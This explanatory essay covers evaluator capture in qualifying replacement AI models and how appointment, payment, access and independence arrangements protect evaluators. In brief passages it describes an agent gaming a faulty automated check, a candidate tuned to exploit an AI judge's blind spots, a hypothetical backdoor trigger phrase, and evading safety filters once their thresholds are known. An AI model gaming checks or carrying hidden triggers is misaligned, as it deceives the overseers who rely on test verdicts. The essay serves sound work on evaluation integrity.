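# Evaluator capture in AI system qualification: how the judge of a replacement is compromised, and how to protect it

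## What qualification is and how an evaluator is captured

Organisations that run AI systems regularly replace the models inside them, because a newer model is cheaper or more accurate, or because a supplier withdraws the old one. Qualification is the process of judging, on evidence and before the switch, whether the new model is good enough for one stated use. The model now in service is the incumbent, and the model proposed to replace it is the candidate. The evaluator is whoever or whatever makes the judgement, and may be a person, a team, a firm, a public body or another AI model. Evaluator capture means that the evaluator's criteria or judgement serve an interested party instead of the people who rely on the verdict. The term has no settled official definition, but the idea goes back to studies of government regulators in the 1950s.

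### The insurer's claims model

Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to sort incoming claims into three queues: immediate payment, a human adjuster, or the fraud team. A vendor offers a cheaper replacement. The insurer draws 1,000 past claims whose correct queue it now knows and runs both models on them. The current model puts 920 in the correct queue.

The acceptance rule, meaning the written tests, thresholds and decision procedure that a candidate has to pass, sets how many claims the candidate must get right. This insurer's rule requires 910. The margin is the largest loss of quality against the incumbent that the rule allows. Here it is therefore ten claims in a thousand, or one percentage point, which the insurer accepts in return for the savings. A fuller rule would also specify whether some mistakes count more than others (paying a fraudulent claim at once costs more than sending an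 honest one to an adjuster) and who decides when two people disagree about the correct queue.

The insurer does not need to know why the candidate does well or badly. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), which maps 348 studies of decision components in AI agents, distinguishes whether a replacement improves the outcome of the task from whether better decisions by the new component explain the improvement. A buyer can act on the first answer alone. The paper also distinguishes a demonstrated gain from the preservation of performance under a stated margin, and the insurer's rule requires only preservation.

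### Error, poor tests, gaming and capture

Now suppose the candidate would sort only 890 of every 1,000 claims correctly in daily use, yet it passes with 912. Such a model would score 910 or more through luck in which claims were drawn in only about 2 per cent of tests, so the insurer has reason to look for another cause.

An evaluator's wrong judgment may be an honest mistake. For example, an analyst using an out-of-date coverage table might mark two dozen wrong answers as right, and a colleague with the current table would find the errors in an afternoon.

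Even if the marking is flawless, the test may be poor. For example, all 1,000 claims might date from the summer and include almost no storm damage, which the candidate handles badly. A poor test can just as easily favor the incumbent. If "the proper queue" means the queue in which a past claim ended up, and staff seldom overruled the old model, the old model's uncorrected mistakes count as right answers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of AI tools that help people audit other AI systems, also points out that a change in observed failures between runs may come from a changed detector or a different set of tests rather than from the system under audit.

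Weak testing is so common that we can infer little from it about anyone's motives or whether an evaluator has been captured. Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons in which researchers had run the full task with both components, and only 14 reported the uncertainty of the difference. Zhang and Chang chose the comparisons for a purpose, so the figure is not a rate for the whole field.

A vendor can game the test by entering twenty versions of its model, all equally mediocre, and putting forward whichever scores best. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version reaches 910 rises from about 2 per cent to more than a third. The test itself may still be sound for a vendor that enters once. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, the finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that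 ranks models by users' preferences, before it released Llama 4.

An evaluator is captured only when someone's hold over it distorts its judgment. For example, an analyst may see that the answers are wrong, or avoid looking closely, because the vendor has a say in the analyst's next contract. The evaluator's reasons distinguish capture from gaming. A vendor that submits twenty versions of its system because nobody thought to limit entries has exploited a gap in the rule, but the same submissions are evidence of capture if the evaluator sells extra entries and has come to depend on the income. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the evaluator would have reached the same verdict on the same evidence from a party that had no hold over it. The answer matters because a better sample of claims can fix a poor test but not an evaluator who wants the candidate to pass.

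### What the theory of regulatory capture adds

Economists first met this problem in government. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He considered control over the entry of new rivals one of the main favours an industry seeks from the state. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

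Those limits protected an incumbent, and a qualification can also wrongly favour one. The insurer's staff may have built the old model, or its supplier may be about to lose the account. Either could press for a rule that the candidate must agree with the incumbent on 98 per cent of claims. But the incumbent misplaces 80 claims in every thousand, so a candidate that made no mistakes would agree with it on only 920 and fail. The vendor, with a sale at stake, has the opposite interest and might persuade the insurer to widen the margin from ten claims to thirty after a disappointing pilot.

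Stigler's evidence also shows how hard capture is to prove. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had already described regulators that industries manipulated. Stigler had found looser truck weight limits in states with longer railway hauls, and took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese make the more damaging point that thinly populated states would have long hauls anyway, and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, which could also explain the looser limits. The insurer's 98 per cent rule is open to the same doubt, because a supplier's lobbying or an honest fear of disruption could have produced the same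 rule.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business historian David Moss define capture more strictly. As quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they count as capture only cases where an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards its own. The distinction between law and application also holds for AI system qualification. Capture of the criteria skews the acceptance rule itself, as the 98 per cent requirement does. Capture of the judgement skews how the evaluator applies a fair rule, for example by letting borderline claims pass. A back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the evaluation, has a good chance of exposing skewed judgement, but it will reproduce the result of a skewed rule because the second party applies the same rule.

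In automated evaluation, software can contain the criteria and make the judgement. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies lessons from the umpiring of military wargames to AI testing. It argues that the author of the scoring rubric and the AI judge, the model that scores the outputs, have the power to decide what an evaluation measures. It also observes that evaluations report neither as a source of variation in the results.

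Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires repetition and intent, which fit a qualification poorly. A replacement may depend on a single verdict, which leaves no pattern to observe, and an AI judge can favour a candidate that resembles it without anyone intending this. Evaluator capture in qualification therefore requires neither repetition nor intent. This makes the concept easier to apply but also easier to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can allege capture. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that even for regulators there are no agreed warning signs, and suggests judging their conduct against the public interest as expressed in enacted statutes. For an insurer, the closest equivalent to a statute is a written statement of what the claims model is for.

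### Collusion between the inspector and the inspected

A regulator governs a whole industry, while an evaluator inspects one party's work on behalf of another. The model in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986) fits the evaluator's position better than a model of regulation does. It has a principal who wants the work done, an agent who does it (a person or firm, not an AI agent), and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's illustration, the agent makes pieces, some of them faulty. The supervisor checks a sample of fixed size, while the principal sees only that the goods have arrived and what the supervisor reports. Here, the insurer is the principal, the vendor is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the 1,000 claims are the sample.

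When every payment is visible, the principal can pay the supervisor the same sum whatever the report contains, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. But if the supervisor and the agent can make hidden payments to each other, both gain when the supervisor reports fewer faults and they share the extra reward. In Tirole's extreme case, the principal then learns nothing from the supervisor at any price and would do better not to hire one. If the principal can later observe an outcome that depends on true quality, it can address this by tying the supervisor's pay to that outcome. For the insurer, the outcome might be the share of claims that customers successfully appeal in the following year.

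Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take forms other than cash, and argued that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. He gave this as one reason organisations use consultancies and rotate officials. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a second bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. An evaluator who never opens the fraud claims has nothing to misreport, so a reader who checks each statement in the report will find them all true.

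What these models leave out is the evaluator who does not know. Tirole's supervisor has seen the faulty pieces and hides them, whereas an evaluator of AI systems may see only what the vendor chooses to show. The main routes to capture are accordingly wider than bribery:

- Money captures an evaluator whose fees or future work depend on a party with a stake in the verdict.
- Pressure, from a manager with a launch date or a supplier with lawyers, makes an unwelcome finding costly to report.
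- Control of access lets a supplier decide which versions, data and records the evaluator may examine, and for how long.
- Familiarity makes an evaluator too ready to accept the explanations of people it has worked with for years.
- Kinship between AI models can lead an AI judge to favour a candidate that shares its developer, its training data or its habits of style.
- Tampering leaves the evaluator's intentions alone and alters the test claims, the scoring code or the records on which it depends.

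### Two meanings of the term in 2026

Papers from 2026 use "evaluator capture" to mean two things. Dave and colleagues use it for the risk that arises when an evaluator depends for revenue on the companies it evaluates. They compare this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from bond issuers before the 2008 crisis and to the Big Four audit firms, and they explore the mechanism in a small simulation. Their evaluator is an institution with a budget, and the concept comes directly from Stigler's regulator and Tirole's supervisor.

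Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, means something else by capture: "A strong optimizer finds the evaluator's errors before it finds the task." Wang's evaluator was a set of automated checks on a simulated robot, and the AI agent that wrote the robot's skills learned to satisfy a faulty check exactly. No one had a financial interest in the result, and Wang declines to call the agent's behavior reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent did what its instructions rewarded.

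By the distinctions made for the insurer, Wang's case begins as a poor test. It becomes capture once an interested party stands to gain from the flaw and the evaluator's verdicts start to favor that party. A vendor that trains its candidate against the insurer's AI judge for long enough may find the judge's blind spots without looking for them, and the judge will then pass bad sorting with complete consistency. An evaluator can therefore end up serving the vendor even with no money at stake, and rules about fees do not cover this case.

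### Five threats to independence

Auditors already classify these dangers in their own work, and their scheme transfers well to AI evaluation. The current Code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) sorts threats to an accountant's compliance with the profession's principles, including objectivity, into five categories. The Code does not bind evaluators of AI systems, so the examples below apply its categories to the insurer's case.

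| Threat | What it means | Example in the insurer's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the judgement | The testing firm hopes to win a yearly certification contract from the vendor |
| Self-review | The evaluator relies on earlier work by itself or its colleagues and fails to assess it properly | The team that tuned the candidate on the insurer's data also scores it |
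| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes its client's or employer's position until its objectivity suffers | The manager who sold the switch to the board runs the test |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship breeds too much sympathy or too little scrutiny | Analysts accept the incumbent supplier's account of its errors, as they have for six years |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively | A supplier hints that a bad report will end the evaluator's access to its models |

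Self-review is the hardest of the five to avoid, because the people who built or tuned a system usually know it best. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones at the time and had better access to the relevant material. It considered them unlikely to be enough on their own, since organisations may be more forgiving of themselves, and cited a commenter who called developers' certification of their own software "a clear conflict of interest". This is a reason for the insurer to let the tuning team run tests and explain failures but have someone else apply the acceptance rule.

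The five categories do not cover everything. Tampering can compromise even a fully independent evaluator. An AI judge related to the model it evaluates poses something like a familiarity threat, but it has no relationship to disclose and cannot decide to be stricter. The Code's definition of objectivity comes closer to addressing this problem, since it rules out undue reliance on technology as well as undue influence by people. IESBA staff guidance (2026) describes how emerging technologies may create or amplify threats to the Code's principles, and a publication on AI is to follow.

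Under the Code, accountants decide whether a threat is tolerable by considering what a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude after weighing the facts that the accountant knew or should have known. The third party need not be an accountant but must know enough to understand the work. One circumstance can create several threats, and the Code requires accountants to consider their combined effect. For example, a testing firm might hope for the vendor's next contract, have worked with the vendor's engineers for years and need the vendor's permission to run the model. The firm might explain away each tie separately, but the insurer has to consider what an informed third party would conclude from all three together.

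## Deciding who appoints and pays the evaluator

A testing firm that hopes for the vendor's next contract has less reason to please the vendor if the insurer hired it. Before a qualification begins, an organisation can decide separately who appoints the evaluator and who pays it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a firm it regulates to undergo an outside review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

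### Five arrangements and their price

The table lists the main choices, starting with the one closest to the party that wants the candidate to pass.

| Arrangement | In the insurer's case | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The team that tuned the candidate scores it | Close knowledge of the system, low expense, no delay | The evaluator marks its own work |
| Separate in-house team | The insurer's risk staff run the test | Knowledge of the claims, and no need to send customers' data outside | The team shares an employer with the people who want the switch |
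| Firm paid by the evaluated party | The vendor hires a laboratory and shows every customer the report | Outside skill, and one test can serve many buyers | The vendor can take its next contract to a kinder laboratory |
| Firm paid by the buyer or a pool | The insurer, or a fund that several companies support, hires the laboratory | The vendor can neither dismiss the evaluator nor hold back its fee | The buyer bears the expense, or someone has to run the fund |
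| Body appointed by a regulator | A public authority names the evaluator | Neither the vendor nor the insurer chooses | It needs legal powers and time, and industry may capture the regulator |

A manager at the buyer who has already promised the board savings may want the candidate to pass as much as the vendor does, and a laboratory that this manager hires will want the manager's next contract. If the insurer pays for the evaluation instead of the vendor, the vendor loses that influence over the laboratory, but the manager may still have it. The insurer can reduce that risk by having its audit committee, rather than its claims department, sign the laboratory's contract.

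Buyer payment also encourages free-riding. If forty insurers are considering the same model, each would rather read a report that another had paid for. A vendor-paid test avoids forty separate bills. Industries that rely on vendor-paid tests usually impose some check on the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across industries, found accreditation schemes in every case where the audited party both selects and pays an outside auditor. Only a minority of the systems required auditors to rotate.

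### What independence consists of

Engineers have long used a finer definition than "in-house" or "external". IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the evaluators did not help to build the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
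- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test and how, and reports its findings without clearing them with the developers first.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluation budget, so that nobody can cut a test short by diverting its money.

By this standard, an outside laboratory can be less independent than an internal department. If the vendor pays the laboratory, supplies the scoring software and picks the 1,000 claims, the laboratory is independent in little more than ownership. The insurer's risk staff could be more independent on all three counts if they drew the claims themselves, wrote their own scoring code, reported to the board's risk committee and had a budget that the claims department did not control.

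A vendor may offer a certificate for its AI management system instead of a test. This system is the set of policies, roles and procedures the vendor uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The general standard bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems, and a certifier that has done a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. The client still chooses and pays its certifier. More importantly for the insurer, the certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI work and is not evidence that this candidate sorts 910 claims in 1,000 correctly.

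### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking appointment and payment away from the audited party comes from industrial pollution audits in India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most of the plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. The rules already contained several of the protections that people now propose for AI evaluators. Audit teams needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the system produced unreliable information.

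Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same economists, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

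The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a modest margin.
- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
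- In the second year pay depended on accuracy as the back-checks measured it. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors of these plants had reported 93 per cent as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it (between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself). The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Their readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' had, which counts against the explanations that plants did just enough to comply or that industry had captured the limit and had it set at a convenient level. The criteria were sound, but the auditors had applied them dishonestly. Across all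 pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and these firms reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of plants just inside the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

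The plants then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. The drop was clearest for water pollutants and came largely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference in average pollution. When the economists capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to believe the extreme values were genuine.

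Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The evidence is strongest for accuracy pay. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.257 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no such jump in the comparison group. That supports a separate effect of the bonus, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is only tentative. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a college had recently rechecked one of their plants. There is no separate estimate for random assignment or central payment.

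The argument for keeping the parts together rests mostly on reasoning, but the reasoning is good. If nobody might recheck the result, a plant can add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee. Rechecking does little if auditors still win contracts by being known for leniency, and an assigned auditor who is paid too little will still skip the measurements. An insurer that adopts only central payment therefore cannot claim the 80 per cent figure.

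Duflo and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, more frequent government inspections. Visits roughly doubled, from two to four a year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires random assignment of auditors.

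### Who pays for a credit rating

Finance offers a cleaner test of payment alone. Until 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the bonds were expected to bring higher fees or because they had weaker credit. A general change in rating method would not obviously produce that pattern.

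Higher ratings are not necessarily worse ones, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict when investors paid. Duflo and colleagues summarise two other studies that bear on this question. Griffin and Tang found that within one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged the securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

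### How far these cases carry over to AI

A vendor that chooses and pays its laboratory can switch to another, as a plant or a bond issuer could, so the laboratory faces the same incentive. The methods for catching a biased verdict carry over less well to AI systems.

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against limits set by law, using procedures that the colleges could repeat. But AI evaluators often help decide what counts as good. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and is a co-author of Kalkar's, says this happens "a hundred percent of the time" in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. If the vendor has influenced those criteria, a back-check will not reveal it. The insurer is better placed than most because it has past claims with known answers and can write the acceptance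 rule before it hires anyone.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. Assigning evaluators at random doesn't remove familiarity when the people involved already know one another.

The cases also differ in how long it takes to discover a bad evaluation. A default may reveal a bad bond rating only after many years, while a college could recheck a smokestack within days. The insurer falls in between. It can repeat the test immediately if the vendor keeps the same version available, and it will see successful appeals within a year or so, but customers who are wrongly rejected and never appeal will not show up in its figures.

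### A simulated evaluator that sells to the companies it ranks

No one has run an equivalent of the Gujarat experiment on AI evaluators. Dave and colleagues simulated a market instead, with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, funders, a regulator and an evaluator that publishes scores. To turn the evaluator into a business, they made four changes:

- Developers could pay for extra submissions, and only their best score counted.
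- Developers that paid also got early information about how new tests would weigh different skills.
- Some developers received an allowance from a parent company to spend on submissions.
- The evaluator earned its income from these fees and from the funders.

In one version of the simulation, AI models make the strategic decisions for the developers, the funders and the regulator. The researchers ran that version twice with the changes and twice without, in matched pairs of 40 simulated months. With the changes, the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction it gave the consumers whose needs best matched the test widened by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Market concentration, measured by an index based on market shares, fell by 0.029. In 30 runs where simple rules made the decisions, concentration rose by 0.041, though a rise of that size could easily be chance.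 The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a paid evaluator helps or hurts the largest developers.

Dave and colleagues rightly present results like these as hypotheses. They chose how much weight each test gives each skill and what consumers need, so the gap partly reflects those choices. No one can observe the true abilities of real AI systems well enough to check the result, and two pairs of runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. The researchers also removed the usual delay in publishing scores to show the mechanism at its strongest. The simulation is further limited as a guide to qualification because none of the four changes lets the evaluator shade a score. It models an evaluator that sells advantages and doesn't test whether dependence on fees makes an evaluator lenient.

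### Current rules and arrangements

Most existing arrangements let the company under evaluation choose its evaluator. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, includes the use of outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to pick their auditors before those standards exist. Kalkar and colleagues consider the Accord self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

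Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access. Disputes over what those evaluators may publish began almost immediately.

The European Union relies heavily on self-assessment. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most of the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, including risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, check their own compliance. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may either check itself or use a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved. If it has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body, but can generally choose which one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that, for the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary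 Code of Practice sets out when developers need independent outside evaluators. The Code makes exceptions for a model that resembles one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

American legislators have taken up the idea of independent verification organisations, private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. Kalkar and colleagues list the following measures as of October 2026.

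| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether the state should use verification organisations |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five organisations; verified companies can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Compulsory yearly audits of large frontier developers for catastrophic risk from 2028, by "financially independent" auditors |
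| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation of organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | A register of AI auditors, which they must join by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence that the state can revoke if the holder loses its independence |
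| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models by federally licensed organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Compulsory assessment of the largest developers every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three leading ones, including a revised FRONTIER Act. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

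None of these measures would require the insurer to have its claims model evaluated. The audits in the Illinois law and the two federal proposals apply to frontier models and their developers, and the other measures provide for a study, voluntary schemes or a register of auditors. California's designation could give the insurer a list of evaluators to hire from, but the insurer would still have to set the terms of appointment and payment in its own contract. A finding about the underlying model would also not cover the insurer's claims queues. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined.

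### Paying through a common fund

Pooled funding would let a whole industry pay for its evaluators without any company choosing its own. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a fund run by a nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would move to another company after a set period. The proposal is inspired by the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began when a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers.

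A fund for evaluators is vulnerable if it depends on companies agreeing to pay. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board, but the Board still needs Meta to top it up. They want legislation to compel payment, as it does for the body that oversees American company auditors. An administrator that neither the AI companies nor the evaluators control would choose evaluators, and a company could object to one only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

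All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and Chowdhury sells evaluations, so people like them stand to gain from such a fund. The claim that companies should be made to pay for evaluation therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's claims, though this conflict of interest does not make the design wrong.

### Should evaluators compete for clients?

A rival proposal from Fathom, and a related one from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, rely on competition between private verifiers. The government would set safety outcomes and license the verifiers. A developer that opted in would need certification from one of them and would gain partial protection from liability. Verifiers whose work failed to secure the outcomes could lose their licences. Supporters expect verifiers to compete by finding better ways to measure safety, which a government department might be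 slow to do.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects licensed evaluators to compete on speed and price, and to give clients only the minimum that the licence demands. The credit-rating agencies had government approval too. Before 2008, when an analyst refused to give a package of loans the top grade, the bank took it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused lost market share at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings arrived roughly a decade later and never threatened its survival. Scholl adds that AI buyers may not insist on strict evaluation, because they do not bear all of the harm. The insurer, for example, loses money when a fraudulent claim gets through, but when it wrongly sends an honest customer to the fraud team, the customer bears much of the harm.

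Fathom relies on institutions around the market, such as codes of independence, accreditation and clear liability. In Fathom's essay, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that people will always suspect partiality in "a pay-for-play business", and he wants accreditors to oversee the auditors. Accreditation can screen out incompetent evaluators, but it does less to protect the impartiality of a competent one that needs the client's business again next year. Gujarat's certified auditors are an example of why accreditation alone should not be relied on.

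Random assignment would break that dependence, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. This objection is serious for Fathom's proposal but weaker for pooled funding. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, evaluators would still compete, but for the approval of the fund's administrator, who would compare their plans, expertise and reviews of their past work before considering price. Gujarat assigned auditors to plants by lottery but still rewarded good work by paying them according to their accuracy.

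That reply holds only where someone can tell an accurate evaluation from an inaccurate one. In Gujarat, a second set of readings served this purpose, and the insurer has claims with known answers. An assessment of catastrophic risk may have nothing comparable, in which case an administrator would have to rely on credentials and reputation. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many questions still lack validated methods, and that the fund administrator and several other bodies in their scheme do not yet exist.

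## Protecting the evaluator's access, time and freedom to report

An evaluator that takes no fee from an AI company can still depend on it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

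The insurer's laboratory would be in a similar position even if the insurer paid its whole bill, because the vendor would still hold the model. The vendor could decide what access the laboratory gets, which engineers may answer its questions, what it may publish, and whether to invite it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators. A buyer has some bargaining power until it signs the purchase contract, so the insurer should settle the laboratory's terms with the vendor before then.

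### Access to the model

How much evaluators can find out depends first on how much of the model they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access shows some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the rest, including the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels that combine model access with information and time.

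| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training | Outline of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds further training, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds operating settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
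| AL3 | Adds activations and full access to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The authors believe that AL1 is the minimum the EU's Code of Practice requires for the most capable models, and that companies can already reach AL2.

Deeper access increases the developer's security risk. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone, and white-box access exposes more. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers or having evaluators work on its premises, but both take staff time. Deeper access also lets evaluators find faults that ordinary questioning misses. Most of the evidence for this comes from models that developers have published in full. When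 Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

Their levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and a buyer does not need to copy them. Black-box access is enough for the insurer to learn whether the candidate sorts 910 claims in 1,000 correctly, provided the laboratory tests the version and settings that will go into service. It would not rule out a backdoor, such as a hidden phrase that sends any claim containing it to immediate payment. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, and a thousand ordinary claims would probably never include the phrase.

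### Information on safeguards

If the candidate sends every claim describing a violent injury to a human adjuster, the laboratory cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the model sorts these claims badly or a safety filter stops it from reading them. The difference matters to the insurer because the vendor could change the filter next month without changing the model.

At the least, a developer can give evaluators a list of its safeguards. It can go further and disclose each filter's error rate and the threshold at which it acts, or let evaluators test the filters directly. This again creates a security risk, because someone who knows a filter's threshold, who for an insurer might be a fraudster, can design inputs that stay below it. The laboratory could reasonably ask to see error rates and production settings in confidence and leave the thresholds out of its report.

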